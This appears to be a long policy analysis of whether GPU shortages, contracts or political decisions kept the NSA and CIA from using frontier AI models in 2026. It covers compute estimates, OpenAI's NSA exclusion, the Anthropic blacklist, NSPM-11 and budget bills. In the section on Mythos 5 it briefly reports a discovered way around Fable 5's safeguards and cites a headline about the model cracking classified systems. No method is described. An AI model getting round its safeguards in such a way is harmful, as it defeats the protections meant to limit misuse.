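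The global scarcity of chips is still a weak explanation for the most basic shortage. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The invented agency's 1,400 GPUs would be 0.007% of that if they were H100s, and even the 35,000 it might need for heavy use of AI agents would be less than 0.2%. The full $9 billion is 1.5% of what the four largest cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026.

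The agencies also don't have to compete for chips on their own, because Amazon buys them on a huge scale and could send a few dozen racks to a classified site. But Amazon also supplies computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues point out in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, and it cannot rent those companies a rack that sits in a classified building. Scarcity therefore makes classified capacity more expensive and gives providers a reason to delay it, but it hardly makes a small system impossible.

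### Could the government have jumped the queue?

US law allows the government to put its orders ahead of other customers'. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets approved agencies attach a rating to a contract. A company must normally accept a rated order and, if necessary to deliver on time, fill it before unrated ones. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers. The rating is either DO, which the Pentagon uses routinely, or DX, a higher rating reserved for a few programmes of the highest national priority.

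The system could probably help with AI chips. Nvidia and Amazon are American companies, and Nvidia could meet a rated order for a few thousand GPUs from its normal production by making another customer wait slightly longer. The government has much less power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so it could not easily use the system to increase the total number of chips, but it would not need to because the agencies' orders are so small compared with Nvidia's output.

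The May report describes a request for new money, a transfer of existing funds and a workaround with Anthropic's model, but it does not mention a priority order. This is weak evidence that the government did not use one, because a rating on a classified contract need not become public. A separate export rule protects American buyers in general. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* says that a company seeking a licence to export H200s to China must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to US customers. This may leave more chips for American companies to buy, but it does not give spy agencies priority over those companies.

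The most likely reason not to use a rating is that the agencies had nowhere to put the chips. The rules do not allow a buyer to use a rating to get goods before it needs them, and an agency would struggle to justify ordering racks that would sit in a warehouse until a building was ready. A rating might have been more useful for the building's transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment, which can also have long waiting times. Officials may also have preferred not to take chips from the AI companies whose models the agencies wanted to use, although a small order would have done those companies little harm.

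### Would buying earlier have helped?

An agency that had bought chips in 2024 would mostly have received H100s and H200s, and OpenAI later built its newest models for different chips. On this view, early buyers would have spent a lot of money and still faced the same shortage in May 2026. By the time Congress passed the 2026 budget, the market had largely switched to newer chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%.

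This objection is right about the newest versions of ChatGPT, but older chips would still have been useful. More Hopper chips would have let the agencies serve more people with GPT-5.2, open-weight models and, according to the May report, Mythos. A Hopper H100 was also worth more in 2026 than three years earlier, for reasons discussed in Patel's interview, so an agency that bought them early would not have wasted its money.

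Suitable buildings would have helped even more, because they outlast several generations of chips. The 1,400 GPUs in the example would need about 1.9 megawatts as H100 servers and 2.7 megawatts as Grace Blackwell racks. Supplying that much electricity was less difficult than providing the racks' concentrated power supply and liquid cooling, but an agency could have prepared a room with both in 2024 and decided later which chips to put in it.

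Nvidia described the 72-GPU Blackwell rack as liquid-cooled when it announced the product in March 2024, so planners could have known from public information what kind of room it would require. But money requested through the normal budget would not have arrived until February 2026, too late to have anything running by May. To meet that date, they would have had to move existing funds in 2024 or persuade Amazon to start building on the promise of later payment. If the work had taken 18 months, as Microsoft's did, a project that began in mid-2024 could have been ready around the end of 2025.

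Such a project would have carried some risk, because OpenAI might have kept supporting Hopper chips for longer, leaving an expensive room half empty, and later racks may need more power than the room could supply. With only 20 racks, the risk would have been small for agencies with a budget of more than $70 billion. But a site for 35,000 GPUs would have needed nearly 500 racks and about 66 megawatts, and in 2024 few officials could have shown that analysts would use it.

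## Were chips the obstacle, or contracts and rules?

More chips alone would not have given the NSA access to OpenAI's models, because the company's agreement with the Pentagon excluded the agency. Nobody has reported a similar barrier at the CIA, where the chip shortage remains the better explanation. The main obstacles to using Anthropic's models were political, and they changed several times within a few months.

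### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to put its models on the classified systems of the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", with limits on autonomous weapons and on monitoring Americans.

Critics feared that the deal would still allow domestic surveillance, and three days later OpenAI announced stricter terms. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. Serving them would require a new agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the exclusion also covered the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. According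 to the San Antonio Observer, Mulligan indicated that OpenAI could consider working with the NSA later if suitable safeguards existed.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had excluded the NSA over surveillance, not hardware, more than 11 weeks before the May report described a chip shortage as hampering the agency's use of ChatGPT. This casts serious doubt on the idea that chips were the obstacle.

OpenAI also said it had not sought a classified contract earlier because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Under the February agreement, OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that help it check whether users are respecting the limits, and cleared OpenAI staff stay involved. On an isolated network, those staff would presumably have to install and update the software from inside, which could delay a new model even if chips were plentiful.

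However, OpenAI's models could also reach top-secret networks through Microsoft's cloud. It is not public whether the NSA used them there, or whether the March terms restrict what Microsoft may sell. If the NSA could buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, the missing contract mattered less than it seems.

A missing contract may also not be what takes longest to fix. If the necessary steps go on at the same time, the earliest possible start is simply the date of the last one:

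- Start date = latest of (contract signed, permission granted, chips installed, system approved)

Suppose the NSA and OpenAI could sign a contract by August 2026, but suitable racks would not be running until August 2027. Signing earlier would not help, while getting the racks six months earlier could let the NSA start using ChatGPT six months sooner. Chips would be the obstacle, even though the contract was also missing in May. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their terms in three days, so negotiations can be much faster than construction. But if the NSA and OpenAI still disagreed about surveillance in August 2027, the NSA could not run ChatGPT on the racks.

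The steps also affect each other. A cloud company may hold back racks until a contract is certain, and a developer has little reason to negotiate over a network that cannot run its model.

### Anthropic and the White House exception

Anthropic's Claude was already on the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with AWS and the software company Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026). In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is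 part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway. By late May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the agency to keep using it. Officials were finalising a classified contract that, according to the May report, would keep the model away from Americans' data and omit the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". The Pentagon did not withdraw the designation, and an appeals court upheld it in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

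The May report presents Wiles's decision as a way around the chip shortage. If so, the White House found it easier to make an exception to its own policy than to get the NSA new hardware. But the NSA also wanted Mythos for its unusual skill at finding software flaws. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had described White House talks about the model in mid-April. The agency would probably have asked for the exception even with plenty of chips.

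### Which barrier applied to whom?

Other suppliers had fewer known problems. Breaking Defense (2026) lists eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements on classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) names two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (SpaceX owns xAI). The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so these agreements do not obviously cover it.

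The table shows what is publicly known about late May 2026.

| Agency and supplier | Hardware | Contract | Policy | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, OpenAI | Reported shortage for the newest models | Pentagon agreement excluded the NSA | OpenAI wanted safeguards first | GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's top-secret cloud; nothing public on newer models |
| NSA, Anthropic | Mythos could run on older chips | Officials finalising a classified contract | Pentagon designation, with a White House exception | Nothing public |
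| NSA, Google | Nothing public | Pentagon agreement; unclear if it covered the NSA | No known barrier | Nothing public |
| NSA, xAI and others | Nothing public | Pentagon agreements; unclear if they covered the NSA | No known barrier | Nothing public |
| CIA, OpenAI | Reported shortage for the newest models | Nothing public | No known barrier | GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's top-secret cloud; nothing public on newer models |
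| CIA, Anthropic | Mythos could run on older chips | Nothing public | Trump's order to all agencies | Nothing public |
| CIA, Google, xAI and others | Nothing public | Nothing public | No known barrier | Nothing public |

The contract and policy columns overlap. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), which promotes procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman as an expert on the subject, notes that the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI in contracts rather than through laws or regulations. OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA is an example.

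The CIA's access to OpenAI's models is the best test of the chip explanation. OpenAI's statement excluded only the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, which do not include the CIA. The CIA may also have been able to buy the models through Microsoft, one of the five companies on its 2020 cloud contract. If it still could not use the newest ChatGPT, a hardware shortage is a more plausible explanation than a missing agreement. This is only moderate evidence for a chip shortage, because so little is public about the CIA's contracts.

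### Why did parts of the NSA lose Mythos 5?

On 12 June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of the same underlying model, with added safeguards. The government had learned of a way around those safeguards, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had similar weaknesses.

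The order restricted both models to US citizens. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down for everyone. The NSA therefore seems to have lost access as a side effect of a rule aimed at foreigners.

It is less clear how much access the NSA lost. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, one person familiar with the matter said that some analysts had received notice they would lose access, and another said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos. Their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations.

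The administration lifted the ban on foreigners after two weeks and gave no public explanation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos, on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

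In June, policy rather than chips kept part of the NSA from using Mythos 5, because access disappeared without any reported change in the agency's hardware. But this is weak evidence about the classified cloud, since a copy of Mythos on an isolated network would have kept working after Anthropic switched off its commercial service. The affected analysts were probably using a service that Anthropic controlled, or they had to stop because their legal authority had ended.

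An earlier White House concern also suggests that some government users depended on Anthropic's own computers. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and worried that more users could limit the government's own access. That concern would not apply to a copy on the NSA's isolated machines, because companies using Mythos on Anthropic's computers would not slow it down. A chip shortage at Anthropic could therefore also limit the NSA's use of AI, and extra hardware on classified systems would only partly relieve it.

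### What did Kosiba mean by access?

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that he described many conversations with frontier-model companies but did not name the companies. He also did not say which models the NSA already had or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

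The only limit the article quotes Kosiba as naming was legal. He said people would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the models' output and the agency's use of the technology complied with the law. The article reports no remark by him about chips, money or unfinished contracts. That omission is only weak evidence that hardware had stopped being a problem, since a senior NSA official would be unlikely to discuss a weakness in top-secret systems at a public event.

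Defense One suggested that "access" could mean the NSA using a model through a service that the company controls, installing a version in a government environment, or getting access to test the security of classified networks. Only installing a version clearly requires chips on the government's side, though security testing may too, depending on where the model runs.

Kosiba may have been thinking largely about testing. An executive order in June had given the NSA a central role in judging which new models have dangerous hacking abilities. Under the order, developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies can decline to give early access but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The agency could do much of this testing on a developer's computers. His remark therefore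 shows that the NSA wanted more than it had, but it does not show whether the agency lacked chips, contracts or early access.

### The June memorandum

President Trump signed a separate directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June, two weeks after the May report. It required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review and update how they buy AI within 120 days, by 3 October. They were to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, so that national security staff would no longer have worse tools than the public.

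The memorandum addressed hardware separately. It gave White House officials 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a plan with the Pentagon, the NSA and others for adequate computing power. The plan was to include high-security AI data centres and a range for testing AI, if Congress provided the money. The White House evidently thought both purchasing and computing power needed work, but did not rank them. A classified annex may contain more detail.

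Other parts of the memorandum could make it harder to agree on contracts. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement gives the company full discretion over its safety software, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. A new contract with the NSA would have to reconcile the memorandum's requirements with the control OpenAI wants to keep.

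Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and mission-critical work. The NSA's "experimental" use of Mythos would fit that description, but it is not public whether the agency has an exception.

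The CIA had started changing how it buys technology before the memorandum. In April, Defense One (2026) reported that the agency had recently announced a new acquisition framework. At an Amazon Web Services event in Washington, CIA Director John Ratcliffe then set out plans to speed up the agency's use of AI, according to Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026). ExecutiveBiz (2026) reports that the CIA also created an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has worked with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX.

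These changes suggest that the CIA's leaders considered its buying process too slow, which gives some support to the view that contracts and rules were the obstacle. But slow buying can also cause a shortage of chips, because it can delay hardware from suppliers such as Dell, which sells servers, and Amazon, which runs the agencies' main classified cloud.

### Evidence from the Pentagon's other networks

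AI deployments can be delayed for months even when they do not need chips on classified networks. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform for unclassified work with 3 million users. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing to launch it "as soon as early July", almost five months after the announcement. The reason for the delay is not public, but a shortage of chips on top-secret networks cannot explain it.

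A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, which shows that contracts and approvals do not always take months. The official did not say which network the model was on. If it was a classified network, it must already have had hardware suitable for at least Google's model.

The removal of Claude may be more informative. By August, officials said, close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude for Government, a version adapted for classified networks, had switched to other frontier models. Those networks must therefore have had enough computing power to run replacements for roughly the same work. In this case a political decision, not a shortage of chips, determined which company's model the military used. However, the replacements may have been older or smaller than the newest ChatGPT, and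 the officials' claim covered military systems, not the CIA's.

### Who had a reason to blame what?

Officials seeking $9 billion had a reason to emphasise chips, which Congress can fund, rather than a dispute over surveillance terms that more money would not settle. But the May report also disclosed that OpenAI would need a separate deal to serve the NSA. If the same officials supplied that fact, they are more credible, because it gave Congress a reason to doubt that chips alone would solve the problem.

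OpenAI's Lehane, whose company would benefit from more government computing power, wrote in his letter to Congress that better cyber defence depended on both access to the strongest models and secure hardware to run them. On access, he cited an OpenAI programme that gives its most advanced cyber models to verified defenders. He did not mention that OpenAI's contract excluded the NSA. A letter about computing power did not have to cover this, but a member of Congress who read only the letter would not have learned of this important barrier.

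In its memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for excessive bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers, but did not mention that its own dispute with Anthropic had removed a supplier from much of the military. Still, by ordering a plan for adequate computing power, the White House implicitly acknowledged a problem that its spokesperson had declined to discuss two weeks earlier.

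Government officials also had opposing reasons for how they described the effects of the Anthropic ban. Pentagon officials, who had imposed it, said the military still had immediate access to the world's most advanced AI. Senior NSA officials, who wanted to keep Mythos, argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. The disagreement continued into September. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that month that the company was still a designated risk, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune". Both sides could be sincere, since a general-purpose chatbot is easier to replace than an exceptional tool for finding software flaws.

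### What would settle the question?

The clearest evidence of a chip shortage would be a case where the contract was signed and the model approved, but the hardware was missing. Records of agencies rationing access to a model would also help. So would a new ChatGPT version reaching analysts within weeks of new racks starting up, with no change in contracts or rules. Microsoft's quick delivery of GPT-5.2 is only a partial example, because it does not show whether the newer models lacked chips or approvals.

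Idle Grace Blackwell racks on a classified network would suggest that contracts or rules were the obstacle, rather than chips. So would a new agreement between OpenAI and the NSA that put the newest ChatGPT into use on existing machines within weeks. The loss and return of Mythos 5 is public evidence of this kind, but Mythos 5 is a different company's model, and the affected staff may not have been running it on classified chips.

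It would be especially useful to compare the CIA and the NSA on the same top-secret cloud after new racks arrive. If the CIA soon had the newest ChatGPT while the NSA was still waiting for a contract, chips would have been the obstacle at the CIA but not at the NSA.

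## How much computing power has been added for classified work since May 2026?

By early December 2026, no company or agency was known to have confirmed that new Grace Blackwell racks were serving the CIA or the NSA on a classified network. Amazon and others have announced very large additions, but most have no delivery date. It is also unclear how much public money will go towards chips, because Congress has not finished the 2027 budget and keeps the details of intelligence spending secret.

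### Large plans with few dates

Amazon has made the two largest promises. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. In August 2026 it announced a plan with Nvidia to build large AI data centres for the government, including 100,000 GPUs for work at Impact Level 6 and above. Level 6, which covers Secret data, is the highest on the Pentagon's scale, so "above" presumably means top-secret systems.

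| Date | Who | What | Level | Due | Running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon | Up to $50 billion for nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Top Secret, Secret and unclassified | Construction to start in 2026; no finish date | No public evidence |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | H200 chips in its classified clouds | Top Secret and Secret | Already available | Yes; number not public |
| May 2026 | National Reconnaissance Office | GPU system for testing AI models | Not public | Already built | Yes; size not public |
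| June 2026 | Amazon | Up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies | Not specified | Until October 2030 | Adds no chips |
| June 2026 | Amazon | Secret Cloud for Industry, for defence contractors | Secret | Already available | Yes; no GPU count |
| June 2026 | Amazon and the National Nuclear Security Administration | Cloud for nuclear weapons data | Secret/Restricted Data | Already authorised | No GPU count |
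| July 2026 | CoreWeave and Leidos | AI cloud in accredited data centres | Compartmented intelligence | No date | No public evidence |
| August 2026 | Amazon and Nvidia | 100,000 GPUs | Secret and above | No date | No public evidence |

MeriTalk noted that Amazon gave no locations or detailed construction schedule for the $50 billion expansion. Amazon's original announcement said the investment "will add" the 1.3 gigawatts. At a conference in Washington the following June, Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, called that capacity a "goal", according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). The change of wording may not be significant, and Amazon did not commit to a date in either statement.

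The 1.3 gigawatts also covers GovCloud, Amazon's unclassified cloud for government customers, and Amazon has not published how much is for classified work. A Grace Blackwell rack of 72 GPUs needs about 135 kilowatts, so even a tenth of the total could power about 960 racks, or 69,000 GPUs.

Some of the new capacity will use Amazon's own Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's. Trainium would probably suit Anthropic's models better than OpenAI's. Amazon named Claude among the models that agencies could use in the new data centres, but that was three months before President Trump's order against Anthropic.

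The 100,000 GPUs will probably be at least as new as the ones the agencies lacked in May. They appear to be part of a wider expansion of 2 million GPUs in 2027 and 2028, which suggests that they will arrive in those years, but Amazon named no date, site or agency for them. Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, describes the wider expansion as a mix of Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.

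Amazon's two plans may also overlap. Amazon has not said whether the 100,000 GPUs will go into the 1.3 gigawatts of data centres it announced in 2025, so adding the two figures could count some capacity twice. If the GPUs came as Grace Blackwell racks, they would need about 188 megawatts, or 14% of the 1.3 gigawatts.

By government standards, 100,000 GPUs is a very large number. Solstice, the Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer, will have the same number of Blackwell GPUs, according to Nvidia. Nvidia and Oracle are building it with the department at Argonne National Laboratory, mainly for scientific research.

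### Why cloud credits add no chips

On 30 June 2026, Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. Amazon says an agency earns credits by moving programs and data from its own servers to Amazon's cloud. Channel Dive reported that an agency receives the credits only as it reaches milestones in the move. The offer runs until October 2030 under an existing contract.

A credit makes computing cheaper for the agency but doesn't add chips to the classified cloud. If all the suitable GPUs are busy, an agency with credits must still wait until one is free or Amazon installs more. The credits could make a shortage slightly worse if lower prices encourage agencies to use more computing. But much of what agencies move to the cloud will probably be databases and other ordinary software, which runs on general-purpose processors instead of GPUs.

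The credits could still help indirectly. An agency that saves on its other computing can spend more on AI, and Amazon has more reason to build when it expects more customers. Moving old servers out could also free electricity and floor space in an agency's own buildings. But $1 billion over more than four years is only about $230 million a year for 18 agencies, or 0.3% of the National Intelligence Program's 2026 budget.

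CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would use the credits. According to Amazon, he also described cutting the time the agency takes to acquire technology from between 12 and 24 months to under six. Faster buying would let the agency order new racks sooner, but Amazon would still need just as long to prepare a building for them.

### A second kind of provider

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI developers, wants to enter this market with Leidos, a defence contractor. On 30 July 2026 they announced that CoreWeave would install its AI cloud in data centres accredited for compartmented intelligence. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*, CoreWeave would supply the computing infrastructure and the software that manages it, while Leidos would help with accreditation and connect the service to the agencies' own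 programs. Agencies could use the service to train, adapt and run models, and to test cyber defences on simulated networks.

This could be faster than building from scratch if the data centres already have their accreditation and enough power and cooling. But the companies gave no GPU count or opening date, and their executives spoke of intentions. Sachin Jain, CoreWeave's chief operating officer, said "We intend to extend those capabilities" to secure government environments.

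Constantin (2026) argues in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint is "not chips but clearance". That describes CoreWeave's position well, because the company has plenty of GPUs and needs approved places to put them. It also fits the May report's account of a lack of suitable classified data centres. But an agency may still be short of chips, because it cannot have a rack that CoreWeave has already promised to an AI company, however many accredited rooms are available. Constantin also points out that CoreWeave depends on a handful of very large customers, so it has a commercial reason to seek government work whether or not the agencies' need is urgent.

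### What is already running?

At least one intelligence agency had GPUs for testing when the May report appeared. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates US spy satellites, had developed a GPU system called the Ultra Dense Environment to test AI models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. The system's size is not public. The office uses AI for jobs such as directing satellites and combining their data, which may involve much smaller models than the newest ChatGPT. The system therefore does not contradict the claim that other agencies could not test frontier models.

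Amazon's Secret Cloud for Industry is also in use, with the weapons maker Northrop Grumman as its first customer. It lets contractors keep their own classified programs in an isolated environment on infrastructure Amazon runs for the Pentagon. Levy said it would cut the time contractors need to set up a classified environment from months to days. This improves access, and it suggests that security approvals can be quick once a provider has a standard design the government already accepts. But Amazon did not announce any new GPUs with the service. If contractors use it to run AI models on classified data, as Amazon hopes, they will add to the demand for chips at the Secret level.

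The Pentagon has Grace Blackwell hardware in at least one place. *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July the Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university for military officers, launched an Nvidia DGX GB300 system for research on weather, cybersecurity and the oceans. The school did not present it as a classified system. But if a naval school could get this hardware two months after the May report, an intelligence agency with a suitable room could probably have gotten small numbers of the chips too.

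Microsoft, Google and Oracle are not known to have announced any new chips for their classified clouds since May. Hoodline (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the Pentagon's May agreements with companies including these three cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 is presumably an informal name for top-secret work. Such an agreement allows a company to offer a service, and the chips may come later or already be there. The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that no chips have been added, because intelligence customers may not let their suppliers publicise a new system.

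### How far would 100,000 GPUs go?

The hypothetical agency with 20,000 staff would need about 35,000 GPUs at peak if everyone used AI agents heavily. Amazon and Nvidia plan nearly three times that many. But Amazon says they are for federal and national-security work in general, so the intelligence agencies would have to share them with the military and perhaps others.

The GPUs would also have to serve separate networks. If half went to Secret systems and half to Top Secret ones, 50,000 would be available for Top Secret work. If the provider split those between two sites, and each had to be able to carry the whole load when the other failed, only 25,000 would be available for everyday use. The next table compares those 25,000 with several estimates of what one agency might need.

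| What the agency's staff do | GPUs needed at peak | Agencies that 25,000 GPUs could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions about documents | 1,400 | 18 |
| Run agents heavily, with 95% of tokens reused at no cost | 1,700 | 14 |
| Run agents heavily, with no reuse, on B300 chips | 20,000 | 1.3 |
| Run agents heavily, with no reuse, at the original speed | 35,000 | 0.7 |
| The same, after two years of 2.5-fold annual growth | 220,000 | 0.1 |

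The result depends almost entirely on how people use the models. If most analysts ask them questions and the software handles repeated input well, 25,000 GPUs could serve all 18 US intelligence agencies, even if each were as large as the hypothetical agency. The same GPUs could fall short for a single agency if everyone starts using agents for work and demand keeps growing.

Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. Any competent operator would reuse some input when running agents, and the provider may not need to keep half its chips in reserve. Many of the GPUs may also be Rubin chips, which Epoch AI expects to handle about 2.2 times as much agent work as the latest Grace Blackwell chips. But the table leaves out testing and training, either of which could occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks.

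The delivery date matters as much as the number of GPUs. If they arrive at the end of 2028, developers will by then be designing models for newer hardware, and the agencies could face the same problem again.

### What happened to the $9 billion and the $800 million?

Amazon's figures allow a rough estimate of what the two sums in the May report could buy. At $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, one rack and its share of the building would cost about $5.2 million. The $800 million of existing funds that the administration was redirecting would then cover about 150 racks, or 11,000 GPUs, and the $9 billion request would cover about 1,700 racks, or 125,000 GPUs. The agencies may well rent the equipment instead, in which case the numbers depend on the price and the length of the contract.

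Even the smaller sum could therefore have bought several times the 1,400 GPUs that the invented agency needs for ordinary questions. No public record shows what the $800 million bought or whether anything has been delivered. As of early December, there was also no public record of Congress approving the $9 billion.

The White House sent Congress a request for extra money in June. *White House Submits $87.6B Supplemental Funding Request to Congress* (Edwards, 2026) puts the total at $87.6 billion, including $21 billion for munitions. *Trump administration asks Congress for $88 billion in supplemental funding* (CBS News, 2026) says the package was meant to help cover the cost of the Iran war. The request also included $12.1 billion for classified programmes. The $9 billion for chips would fit within that amount, but no known source connects the two, and a war creates many other secret expenses.

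### The 2027 bills

Congress's annual intelligence authorization act sets policy and approves spending levels, but separate appropriations acts provide the money. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version of the 2027 authorization bill 14 to 3 on 21 May, the day before the May report. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July and said it was "significantly increasing funding" for access to frontier models and their use in intelligence and cyber work.

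The House committee's statement is the clearest public sign that Congress wants to spend more on AI for the agencies. But "access and use" could cover licences and staff as well as chips, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) found no further details of the funding in the unclassified text. Members of Congress may also have trouble tracking the spending. In the same bill, the committee complains that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding is missing from the budget documents the agencies send to Congress.

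The Pentagon has publicly requested much larger sums. DefenseScoop reported a 2027 request of $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and highly secure data centres. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which probably includes much of the AI Arsenal. The administration wanted this money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority.

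Appropriators in both chambers dislike this approach. Before approving its own defence bill in June, the House committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reported that the committee also added a requirement to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases. The requirement could slow any Pentagon plans to build on its own land.

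In November, Senate appropriators released a draft bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists about $55.7 billion of that for long-term munitions contracts, the Golden Dome missile shield and F-35 fighters. That leaves at most roughly $13 billion for AI infrastructure, less than a third of the $46 billion. The summary's opening list of priorities, which includes munitions and shipbuilding, does not mention AI computing. Money for the intelligence agencies' chips could still be in the classified part of the bill.

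The Senate Appropriations Committee also gives a practical reason to doubt that one-time money would bring chips quickly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that the government had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

None of these plans had become law by the beginning of December. The Senate bill was still a committee proposal, with no debate scheduled, and the government had temporary funding only until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, in remarks summarised alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for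 DAF*. Coons's party opposes the plan, but if he is right, the Pentagon will have to find another way to pay for most of its new AI data centres.

### New demand at the NSA

In September 2026, a news report based on anonymous sources put the NSA's spending on testing AI models in the billions of dollars, with computing power as the largest cost. If the figure is right, testing has become a major source of demand for computing power.

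The $1 billion is far more than the tests described earlier would cost. It would pay for almost 14,000 GPUs at Amazon's apparent cost per rack, and one copy of the invented model needs only 32. At $5 per million tokens, it would instead buy 200 trillion tokens, enough for about 67 million attempts at a long software task, which is more than anyone needs to judge whether a model is accurate.

Testing a model's hacking ability, which has been part of the NSA's job since June, takes more work. An agent may need hours to break into a realistic simulated network, and testers have to repeat each attempt many times because the results vary. NSA staff may also be using the models to search real software for flaws and counting that as testing. The billions could cover several years, or include data centres the agency will use for other things.

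Deadlines also increase the number of chips needed. A set of tests that would keep 32 GPUs busy for a year needs about 390 GPUs to finish within the 30 days of early access that developers may offer. If two developers submit models in the same month, the agency needs twice as many GPUs, and some of them may then sit idle until the next release.

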